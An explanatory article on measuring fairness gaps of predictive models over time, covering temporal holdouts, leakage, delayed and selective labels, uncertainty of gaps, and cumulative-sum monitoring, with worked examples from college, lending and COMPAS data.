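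The outcomes in the training data must also be complete by the cutoff. The homelessness model for Allegheny County predicts outcomes over 12 months. For the version dated 1 January 2019, Baumann reports that the latest outcome window in the training data ran from 1 January 2018 to 1 January 2019. A window that started in October 2018 would have included outcomes from the test year. The researchers also included earlier 12-month windows, going back in three-month steps to January 2013, so that the model could learn from people who had used homelessness services only before 2018.

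One cutoff is rarely enough. In *Beyond IID*, a 2026 benchmark of 142 data sets, the researchers let each application determine how far ahead to test, then moved the cutoff back by that amount several times. They dropped any cutoff that left less than half of the data for training. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained a model up to each cutoff and tested it on every period, which gives a matrix of results. They measured overall performance, but the same layout works for a group gap. These invented figures are equal opportunity gaps (A minus B), in points:

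| Trained on entrants up to | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +4 | +6 | +15 |
| 2023 | | +5 | +14 |
| 2024 | | | +13 |

Each row shows one model's results in successive years, and each column compares models on the same students. The gap in 2025 is large for all three models, so most of the rise comes from that year's students, and retraining would have helped only a little. A college that tested only on 2024 would have missed the rise, and testing only on 2025 would have shown the large gap but not that the year was different.

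Results can vary considerably from one cutoff to another. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tested predictions of which lines of software programmers would delete first. Over five cutoffs, the share of pairs ranked in the right order ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. For predictions of which lines programmers would revise, the share stayed between 0.70 and 0.76. Galdón-Clavell calls an audit at a single date "a snapshot of a moving target" because Barcelona's shortlisting gap changed so much in five years.

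### People on both sides of the cutoff

Splitting by date can leave records from the same unit (a drive, loan, learner or hospital stay) on both sides of the cut. Hendel cut the data at the 80th percentile of time and found that 95% of drives, 75% of loans, 64% of learners and 52% of intensive care stays had records on both sides. Only the figures for drives and loans describe a true temporal holdout. For learners and hospital stays, time is counted from each unit's own start, so the cut separates early records from late ones instead of one calendar period from another.

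To measure the effect of this overlap, Hendel trained two models on equal numbers of records and tested them on the same later records. Only one model's training data included earlier records of the test units. The overlap raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. Leaving a time gap between training and testing reduced these gains to 0.019 and 0.032, though the gain for mortgages was still clearly above zero.

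Overlap can create a gap between groups if one group returns more often than another, though Hendel did not compare groups of people. Suppose a bank's model correctly identifies 90% of reliable borrowers whose earlier loans were in its training data, and 60% of those who were not in that data. These rates are the same in both groups, and each group has 100 reliable borrowers in the later period.

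| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returning borrowers recognized | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| New borrowers recognized | 30 of 50 | 54 of 90 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 63% |

The equal opportunity gap, A minus B, is +12 points, even though the model treats both groups alike among new borrowers and among returning borrowers. If the bank will use the model only on new customers, the correct gap is zero. But if it will also score returning customers, in the same proportions, the 12-point gap is real. The bank will reject reliable borrowers in group B more often because fewer of them have a history with it, and a test without returning customers would miss this.

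So the bank should decide whom the model is for before removing anyone from the data. If the model is meant for newcomers, the bank can remove anyone in the training set from the test set. It could instead remove these people's earlier records from the training set, but the test set would still contain long-standing customers, who may differ from newcomers in other ways. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which uses posts from question-and-answer websites, keeps each user in only one part of the data so that its fairness metrics describe unseen users. Splitting by user does not by itself ensure that the test data come later than the training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that clinical data on the same patients over time may need to be split by both person and date.

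If the model will score returning people, their earlier records can stay in training, as long as everything in them was known when the prediction was made. Hendel tested this on forecasts of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive care. The inputs used the patient's last known value for each missing measurement. Splitting each patient's hours at random between training and testing raised the AUC by 0.151 compared with keeping test patients out of training. The advantage disappeared (−0.007) when the only hours from test patients in training were earlier ones with outcomes already known. But those earlier hours were all free of sepsis, so the model could learn little from them about who would develop it. Old records might help more at a bank that knows which returning borrowers defaulted last time.

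The unit that repeats can also be larger than a person. In the software study, the share of pairs in the right order was 0.83 when the researchers split lines by file, but about 0.75 when they kept together all the lines a programmer had added at once. Members of one household applying for the same benefit could have a similar effect.

### Outcomes and group labels that arrive late

The most recent records matter most in a later-period test, but they are also the most likely to lack outcomes. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*. Using data on 42,112 clinical trials, they wanted to predict, before a trial began, whether it would have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. They first considered testing on the 15% of trials that had started most recently. But their data included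 only trials that had ended, so any recently started trial in it had to be short. Short trials also tend to enrol fewer people, so the test set would have had too many short, small trials.

Hêche and colleagues sorted the trials by completion date instead, which made the training and test sets more alike. But a trial that ran from 2012 to 2022 could then be in the test set while one that ran from 2017 to 2019 was in training, so the model would learn from an outcome nobody could have known when the test trial started. A stricter solution is to keep sorting by start date but end the test period early enough for nearly every trial in it to have finished. This makes the test data older, but the model has to predict outcomes as it would in real use.

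Delays distort the measured gap between groups when they are longer in one group. Suppose 100 students in each group will eventually pass the first year, some only after resitting an exam in August. The model predicts a pass for 90% of those who pass without a resit and 50% of those who pass after one.

| | Group A | Group B | Equal opportunity gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes known in July | 81 of 90 = 90% | 54 of 60 = 90% | 0 |
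| All passes, known in September | 86 of 100 = 86% | 74 of 100 = 74% | +12 points |

A test in July would find no gap, because the students the model tends to miss don't have their results yet, and more of them are in group B. The college should wait until September, or test on the previous intake.

Using only the outcomes already known can be worse than waiting for full follow-up. The news organization ProPublica published the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received risk scores in 2013 and 2014. Its records of new arrests end around 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica left these late entrants out of its two-year file if they had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

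| | Base rate, original file | Base rate, corrected | Precision, original file | Precision, corrected | False positive rate, both files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51% | 43% | 63% | 55% | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 39% | 30% | 59% | 49% | 23.5% |

Correcting the mistake did not change the gap in false positive rates, which was central to ProPublica's claim of racial bias, because the mistake had added only people who had reoffended. The precision gap (Black minus white) rose from 4 to 6 percentage points after the correction. The mistake would have distorted a temporal holdout much more. Deho and colleagues treated the COMPAS data as undated, but ProPublica's file does record screening dates. Everyone in the file screened after 1 April 2014 had reoffended, so a test on those months would have shown 100% precision for both groups, and the false positive rate could not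 have been calculated. Barenstein corrected the file by dropping everyone screened after that date.

Group labels can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examines 5.3 million US primary care patients whose race was eventually recorded. For 73% of them it was recorded late, and the delays differed between racial groups. The paper reconstructs what an analyst would have seen right after the first quarter of 2018, when only 59% of that quarter's patients had a recorded race. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients seemed to have almost the same rate of high blood pressure. Three years later, with nearly all labels recorded, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 percentage points. This gap is in health rather than in a model's predictions, but a fairness test needs the same labels. Estimating race from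 names and addresses did not reliably fix the errors, so it is safer to check how complete the labels are in each period before comparing periods.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) says that a fairness measure should at least refer to the population on which the bank will use the model, which means all applicants. If the bank tests a new model only on people it approved in the past, the measured fairness gap depends on its past approval policy.

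Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay. In group A, 80 have a long credit history and 20 a short one. In group B, 40 have a long history and 60 a short one. The new model would approve 90% of those with long histories and 30% of those with short ones. The table shows the model's true positive rate among people whose repayment the bank observed.

| Past approval policy | Group A | Group B | Equal opportunity gap, A minus B |
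|---|---|---|---|
| Long histories only | 72 of 80 = 90% | 36 of 40 = 90% | 0 |
| Also half of those with short histories | 75 of 90 = 83% | 45 of 70 = 64% | +19 points |
| Everyone | 78 of 100 = 78% | 54 of 100 = 54% | +24 points |

The true gap is +24 points in every row. If the bank relaxed its policy around the cutoff date, the measured gap would jump from zero to +19, and a developer could easily mistake this for a change in the applicants. To avoid this mistake, the developer can compare the two periods only among people whom both policies would have approved. That comparison is fair over time, but it doesn't measure the gap among everyone else.

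Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out an extreme case. If a bank measures the equal opportunity gap of its own approval decisions using only approved applicants, the result is always zero, since every reliable borrower in the data got a loan. They also work out what happens if the bank fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. For the gap in the share of applicants able to repay,

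measured gap = true gap + (A's rejection rate × A's prediction error) − (B's rejection rate × B's prediction error),

where the error is how much the predictions overstate repayment among rejected applicants. If they overstate it by 10 points in both groups, and the bank rejects 20% of group A and 50% of group B, the measured gap is 2 − 5 = −3 points away from the true one. If the bank later rejects 20% of both groups and the prediction error stays the same, the mistake vanishes. The measured gap then rises by 3 points, even with identical applicants.

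Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested how much missing outcomes matter, using 7,414 personal loan applications to an Australian bank. The bank had funded only 44.9% of them, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults, based on the real ones, to have an outcome for every applicant. For every method they tried, testing only on funded applicants understated the difference in average predicted risk between people from disadvantaged areas and others.

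Training on estimated outcomes for the unfunded applicants mostly gave better rankings than leaving those applicants out. This approach assumes that funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded information are equally likely to default. The artificial data met that assumption by design, but real data may not, for example if loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview. A bank can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, although it has to accept some losses.

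### Choices to settle before looking

The developer should look at the later data only to calculate the final results. Suppose the college tries 20 thresholds on its 2025 entrants and reports the one with the smallest gap. That gap is small partly by luck, so it will probably be larger for the 2026 entrants. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that looking at test results can influence the next choice of model or threshold, even if no test record enters the training data. Hêche and colleagues avoided this by choosing their threshold and calibrating their probabilities on a separate validation set, then leaving both unchanged for the test.

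The same applies to preprocessing, which *bioLeak* (2026) warns can be a subtle source of temporal leakage. Comparisons between preprocessing methods can also mislead. In Hendel's sepsis data, filling gaps with the last known value beat filling them with a regression model by 0.079 AUC when training and test shared patients, but by only 0.006 when they did not. A developer who compared the two methods on shared patients would have overestimated the advantage for new patients.

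The college should also define its groups in advance. Ceross and Zhu cite research showing that merging groups or excluding some people can change a fairness score even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in group A, 75% among 300 passing students in group B, and 50% among 30 passing students in group C. The largest gap is +30 points (A minus C). If the college merges B and C, their joint rate is 240 out of 330, or 73%, and the gap falls to +7 points. There may be good reasons to merge a group as small as C, but the college should decide before it knows which version looks better.

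### When a random split is the right choice

The right split depends on which transactions the model will score. In an example from *Beyond IID*, Alice looks for fraud among past transactions for investigators to follow up, while Bob wants to stop new fraudulent transactions as they happen. A random split suits Alice because her model will score transactions from the same period as its training data, and a temporal split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob needs a temporal split because his model will score later transactions. If Alice also wants to know whether her model wrongly flags one group of customers more than another, she should measure that gap on a random split too.

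Random splits can also help Bob before the final test, when developers usually compare candidate models on a validation set held out from the pre-cutoff data. One option is to use the latest of these records for validation, since they most resemble the future. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) compared this option with two alternatives for 11 kinds of model, always testing on still later data.

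| Validation records | Average change in later performance | Average change in its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest records before the cutoff | baseline | baseline |
| Random records | +2.17% | +154% |
| Records from before the training period | +2.18% | +17% |

Random validation gave better models on average, but much less consistent ones. The average seems to be better mainly because validating on the latest records keeps them out of training, where they are more useful. In separate tests with three of the models, training right up to the cutoff improved performance by 1.62%. Validating on older records, as in the last row, also leaves the latest records for training and avoids most of the instability.

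*Beyond IID* found instead that validation sets split by time or group led to slightly better models than random validation sets did. The two studies may not conflict. *Beyond IID* divided the training data into eight blocks, by time for temporal tasks, and held out each block in turn. For the traditional models, it then averaged the predictions of the eight resulting models. Seven of those eight had trained on the latest block, so little of the most recent information was lost.

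Random validation is also risky if the data contain near-copies. In the icebreaker data, Chittamuru and colleagues found that the family of models that did better on the random split did worse than the other on the chronological split, which tests models on later data.

Cai and Ye did not measure fairness, and a validation set that is good for choosing an accurate model may not be good for choosing a fair one. How the developer chose the model also doesn't matter for the final report. Suppose the college uses a random validation set of 2021–2023 entrants to pick one of five models. The chosen model's equal opportunity gap (A minus B) is +4 points on that set and +11 points among the 2024 entrants. The college should report +11 as the gap on later students, even though the random set may have been the best way to choose the model.

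## How uncertain a later-period gap is, and how to compare it with the cross-validated one

Suppose the college tests its model on one later intake and finds an equal opportunity gap (A minus B) of +10 points. If 400 students in group A passed that year but only 60 in group B, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

### The standard error of a gap

If the model has the same chance *p* of recognizing each passing student in a group, the measured true positive rate among *n* such students has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent. The variances therefore add up, even though the gap is a difference:

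standard error of the gap = √[*p*(A)(1 − *p*(A))/*n*(A) + *p*(B)(1 − *p*(B))/*n*(B)].

With a rate of 0.7 in both groups, the standard error is √(0.21/400 + 0.21/60) = √(0.000525 + 0.0035), or about 0.063. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, about ±0.12, so a measured gap of +10 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −2 to +22 points. A model with no true gap would produce a measured gap of at least 10 points, in either direction, about one time in nine.

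Group B accounts for 87% of the variance. Doubling the number of passing students in A would only reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 6.1 points, while doubling the number in B would reduce it to 4.8. For an interval of ±5 points, the college would need more than 320 passing students in B, however many it had in A. At 60 a year, collecting that many would take over five years, and the gap may change in the meantime.

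Shorter periods make the problem worse:

| Test period | Passing students, A and B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2,000 and 300 | 2.8 points | ±6 points |
| One year | 400 and 60 | 6.3 points | ±12 points |
| One quarter | 100 and 15 | 12.7 points | ±25 points |

Even if the true gap never changed, the highest and lowest of four quarterly gaps would typically be about 26 points apart, which would look like drift on a chart.

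A small test can also miss a real gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested audit methods on synthetic patient records and calculated how large a gap would have to be for an audit to detect it 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points for the college's one-year test. Their audit found no significant gap by age in any of 16 disease tasks, but the average measured gap was 11 points and the smallest detectable one was 33, so the audit could not have told a fair model from a moderately unfair one. Their formula assumes that every group is as small as the smallest, so it somewhat overstates the smallest detectable gap.

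### Test people, training runs and periods

The standard error above covers only the variation from which students happened to be in the test set. The gap also varies with training. With slightly different past students, or different random choices during training, the college would have a different model and a different gap on the same later students.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this kind of variation on the COMPAS data. For each of ten train-test splits, they trained 101 logistic regressions on bootstrap samples. The false positive rate was higher for non-white than for white defendants by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and the standard deviation of this gap was 1.8 points. They did not report how often the gap reversed, but if the gaps were roughly normally distributed, about one in eight would have shown a higher rate for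 white defendants. Part of the spread may come from differences between the ten test sets.

However, the paper's false positive and false negative rates seem to be shares of the whole group, rather than of its negatives and positives, respectively. In the tables for other data sets, the two rates add up to the overall error rate, apart from rounding. If half of the non-white and 60% of the white defendants did not reoffend, the usual false positive rates would be about 29% and 21%. The gap would then be about 8 points with a standard deviation of about 3, and would rarely change sign. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair after allowing for variation between models.

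*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) gives clearer evidence that a gap can change sign, though it examines models that predict people's occupations rather than COMPAS. The gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons was negative in most samples of 10,000 or 20,000 records, but positive in some. The test sets shrank along with the training sets, and at the smallest size they contained only 41 predicted surgeons, so the reversals may come as much from the test samples as from the training samples.

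If the college has one model and will keep it, only that model's gap matters, and the college can ignore training variation. If it retrains every year or is choosing between algorithms, it should measure training variation by training several models on resampled past data and testing them all on the same later students. The error bars in Deho and colleagues' study show this variation but not the variation from sampling later students.

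The remaining source of uncertainty is the period itself, since 2025 may have been an unusual year. Only data from more periods can show how much this matters. Suppose one model's gaps in five successive years are +2, +15, +6, −4 and +11 points. Their variance is 55.5. Sampling error alone, with a standard error of 6.3 points, would produce a variance of about 40. The remaining 15 or so reflects real differences between years, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Five years are too few to estimate this variation well, but leaving it out of a forecast for the next intake will understate the uncertainty.

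### What repeating cross-validation can and can't do

Shuffling the same records again gives different folds and a slightly different gap. Averaging over many shuffles removes this noise, but every repeat uses the same students from the same years.

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) shows how much certainty repeated splits add. It proves a central limit theorem for estimates averaged over several random splits, so a developer can calculate a confidence interval even though each record is used for both training and testing. The theorem covers differences between groups in squared error or in the share of correct predictions, and a true positive rate gap should also fit its general form. The model can be of any complexity, as long as the trained model approaches some limit as the data grow.

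A single random split that tests on a fifth of the records has five times the variance of a test that uses them all. With *M* random splits, each testing on a share π of the records, the multiplier is (1/π + *M* − 1)/*M*, so ten splits bring it down to (5 + 9)/10 = 1.4. In cross-validation every record is tested equally often, and the multiplier is 1 from the start. If using every record gives a standard error of 4 points, the large-sample results are:

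| Procedure | Variance multiplier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 80:20 split | 5 | 8.9 points |
| Ten random 80:20 splits | 1.4 | 4.7 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation, once | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation, 40 times | 1 | 4.0 points |

The 40 repeats are still useful, because another analyst with different random folds will get nearly the same gap and reach the same conclusion about its significance. But the interval is for the average gap across the models trained in the different folds, when tested on new people from the same distribution. Fava assumes i.i.d. data throughout, so the interval doesn't account for any change among later students.

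### Comparing the two gaps

Suppose cross-validation on five past years, with 2,000 passing students in A and 300 in B, gives a gap of +3 points, and the later test gives +13. The intervals are about −3 to +9 and +1 to +25, so only the later one excludes zero. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is √(2.8² + 6.3²), or about 7 points, which gives the 10-point increase an interval of about −4 to +24. The college has some evidence of a gap among the later students, but not that the gap has grown.

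If there is a real difference, it could come from the people tested or from the records used in training. The college can separate the two by training one model on past records only and another on a mixture of past and later records, then testing both on past and later records that neither has seen. Suppose it has 5,000 past and 1,250 later records:

1. It sets aside a fifth of each for testing, which leaves 4,000 past and 1,000 later records.
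2. It trains the past-only model on the 4,000 past records.
3. It trains the mixed model on 3,200 past and 800 later records, so that both models have 4,000. It also matches the number of records from each group, because a small group can gain a lot from a few extra records.
4. It rotates the test fifths until every record has been in one, keeping all of a person's records in the same fifth.

The equal opportunity gaps (A minus B) might be:

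| | Tested on past records | Tested on later records |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on past records only | +4 points | +14 points |
| Trained on past and later records | +5 points | +8 points |

The difference across the top row is the effect of the change in population. The same kind of model, trained on the same records, has a gap 10 points larger among the later students. The difference down the right-hand column is the effect of temporal leakage. Training on other later records makes the gap among the same later students 6 points smaller than it would have been in use.

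Ordinary shuffled cross-validation corresponds to the bottom row. If a fifth of each group's passing students are in the later period, it gives a gap of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = +5.6 points, against +14 for the temporal holdout. How much of the 8.4-point difference is due to leakage depends on the order in which the training data and test students are changed. Changing the training data first attributes 6 points to leakage and 2.4 to including past students in the test. Changing the test students first, while still training on past records, attributes 8 points to the test students and only 0.4 to the change in training. The college should therefore report all four gaps instead of a single percentage "due to leakage".

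### Resampling people and pairing models

The standard error formula assumes that every record comes from a different person. Suppose the 60 positives in group B come from 20 people with three records each, and the model always gives a person's records the same prediction. Group B then contributes only 20 independent results, and the interval for the gap widens from ±12 to ±21 points.

When people have more than one record, the developer should resample whole people, because resampling records one by one would treat three records of the same person as three people. The developer draws people at random with replacement from each group in the later test set, includes all the records of each person drawn, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an interval. If the same people appear in both the past and later test sets, the developer should use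 the same draw of people for both. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from who was tested, unless the developer also resamples the training data and retrains the model each time. Even then, it doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of period.

Two models can be compared more precisely when both make predictions for the same later people, as in Ceross and Zhu's census study. Suppose the old model recognizes 36 of the 60 passing students in B. The new one recognizes 42, adding eight that the old one missed and missing two that it recognized. In A, both recognize 280 of 400, with 12 gained and 12 lost. The gap in recognition rates between A and B therefore falls from +10 points to zero. Only students whose predictions changed contribute to the uncertainty, so the interval for this 10-point fall is about ±10 points. It would be about ±18 points if the college had tested each model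 on different students.

Pairing can also show how reliable a correction is. Roy and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected models on the same held-out patients in 48 runs. Using a separate threshold for each group narrowed the equalized odds gap in every run. Recalibrating the scores within each group produced an average change close to zero, but it narrowed the gap in 19 runs and widened it in 28.

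Fava shows that when two models perform almost equally well in cross-validation, the usual interval for their paired difference can be too narrow, and develops a test that accounts for the dependence between splits. Comparing two finished models on one later test set avoids that dependence.

### Why small test sets look less fair

Because absolute gaps can't be negative, a model with no true gap will show an average absolute gap of about 0.8 standard errors. In the college's example, that average is 2.3 points with five years of students, 5 points with one year and 10 points with one quarter. A developer who compares absolute gaps from cross-validation and a smaller temporal test could conclude that fairness has worsened when it hasn't changed. The bias is much smaller when the true gap is large. With a true gap of 10 points and a standard error of 6.3 points, the average absolute gap is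 about 0.3 points too high.

Taking the largest gap among many groups adds to the problem. If the true positive rate is 70% in every group, the average difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is approximately:

| Number of groups | 60 positives per group | 600 positives per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 18 points | 6 points |

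In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the largest average gap was 70 points, among 14 combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest combination had about three positives.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six of the summary measures they examined. For the variance between groups they could calculate it exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

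Subtracting the last term corrects the estimate. The calculation for the college's five years used the same subtraction, with years in place of groups. Ordinary bootstrap intervals are still wrong after this correction, because resampling adds the sampling noise a second time. In simulations with 100 groups on which the model performed equally well, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance included the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. With this change, more than 99% of the intervals included zero.

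The correction can change a conclusion about real data. For a model trained on the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, while the corrected intervals included a difference of zero. This doesn't show that the rates are equal, since the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

With two groups, keeping the gap's sign is enough to avoid the bias. If the college has to use absolute gaps, it can draw many random test sets from its past records, each with 400 passing students from A and 60 from B. It can then count how often the gaps in these sets are at least as large as the later one.

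### Cumulative-sum alarms after deployment

Once the model is in use, the college can measure the gap again whenever new results arrive. If it tests each new gap at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. With 12 independent tests and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Each test also uses only the newest results, so a series of moderately large gaps might never trigger an alarm.

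A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence, as Narla's monitor did with each excess over a fixed limit. Here the limit is the usual gap plus a small allowance for ordinary variation, and the running total cannot fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + measured gap − usual gap − allowance).

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the usual gap is +5 points, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 15:

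| Period | Measured gap | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | +9 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | +12 | +5 | 7 |
| 5 | +11 | +4 | 11 |
| 6 | +14 | +7 | 18, alarm |

This monitor would miss a gap that moved from +5 to −10, because it only adds up increases. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, keep a second total for decreases. They monitor a performance measure such as sensitivity, but the same method works for a signed gap.

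Roy and colleagues tested a one-sided monitor on the equalized odds gap between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, and patients with commercial insurance. They simulated 16 diseases in three patient populations, giving 48 runs of 40 periods with 1,200 patients each. The first eight periods set the baseline gap, and the thresholds were multiples of the gap's standard deviation in those periods. From the twentieth period, the model missed more and more cases among the uninsured and Medicaid patients.

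| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay, in periods | False alarms | Periods per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, the model scored about 3,000 patients on average between the change and the alarm. The averages leave out changes the monitor never detected, so they understate the delay, especially at the highest threshold.

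The errors clustered in particular populations. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit another. This warning is plausible, but three populations are too few to establish a pattern, and their significance test (*p* = .002) seems to treat runs from the same population as independent.

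The short baseline may explain many of the false alarms. The gap's standard deviation was about 0.05, so a baseline averaged over eight periods would typically be off by about 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005. If the baseline were 0.03 too low, the total would grow by 0.025 per period even with no real change and pass the average threshold of 0.31 after 13 periods. The baselines were indeed lower and more variable in the population with the false alarms, where they averaged 0.19.

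A college with one intake a year would wait much longer for an alarm. With a standard error of 6.3 points, a threshold of four standard errors is about 25 points. If the allowance is 3 points and the gap widens by 10 points, the total grows by about 7 points a year. The alarm would then typically come in the fourth year after the change, once that year's results are known.
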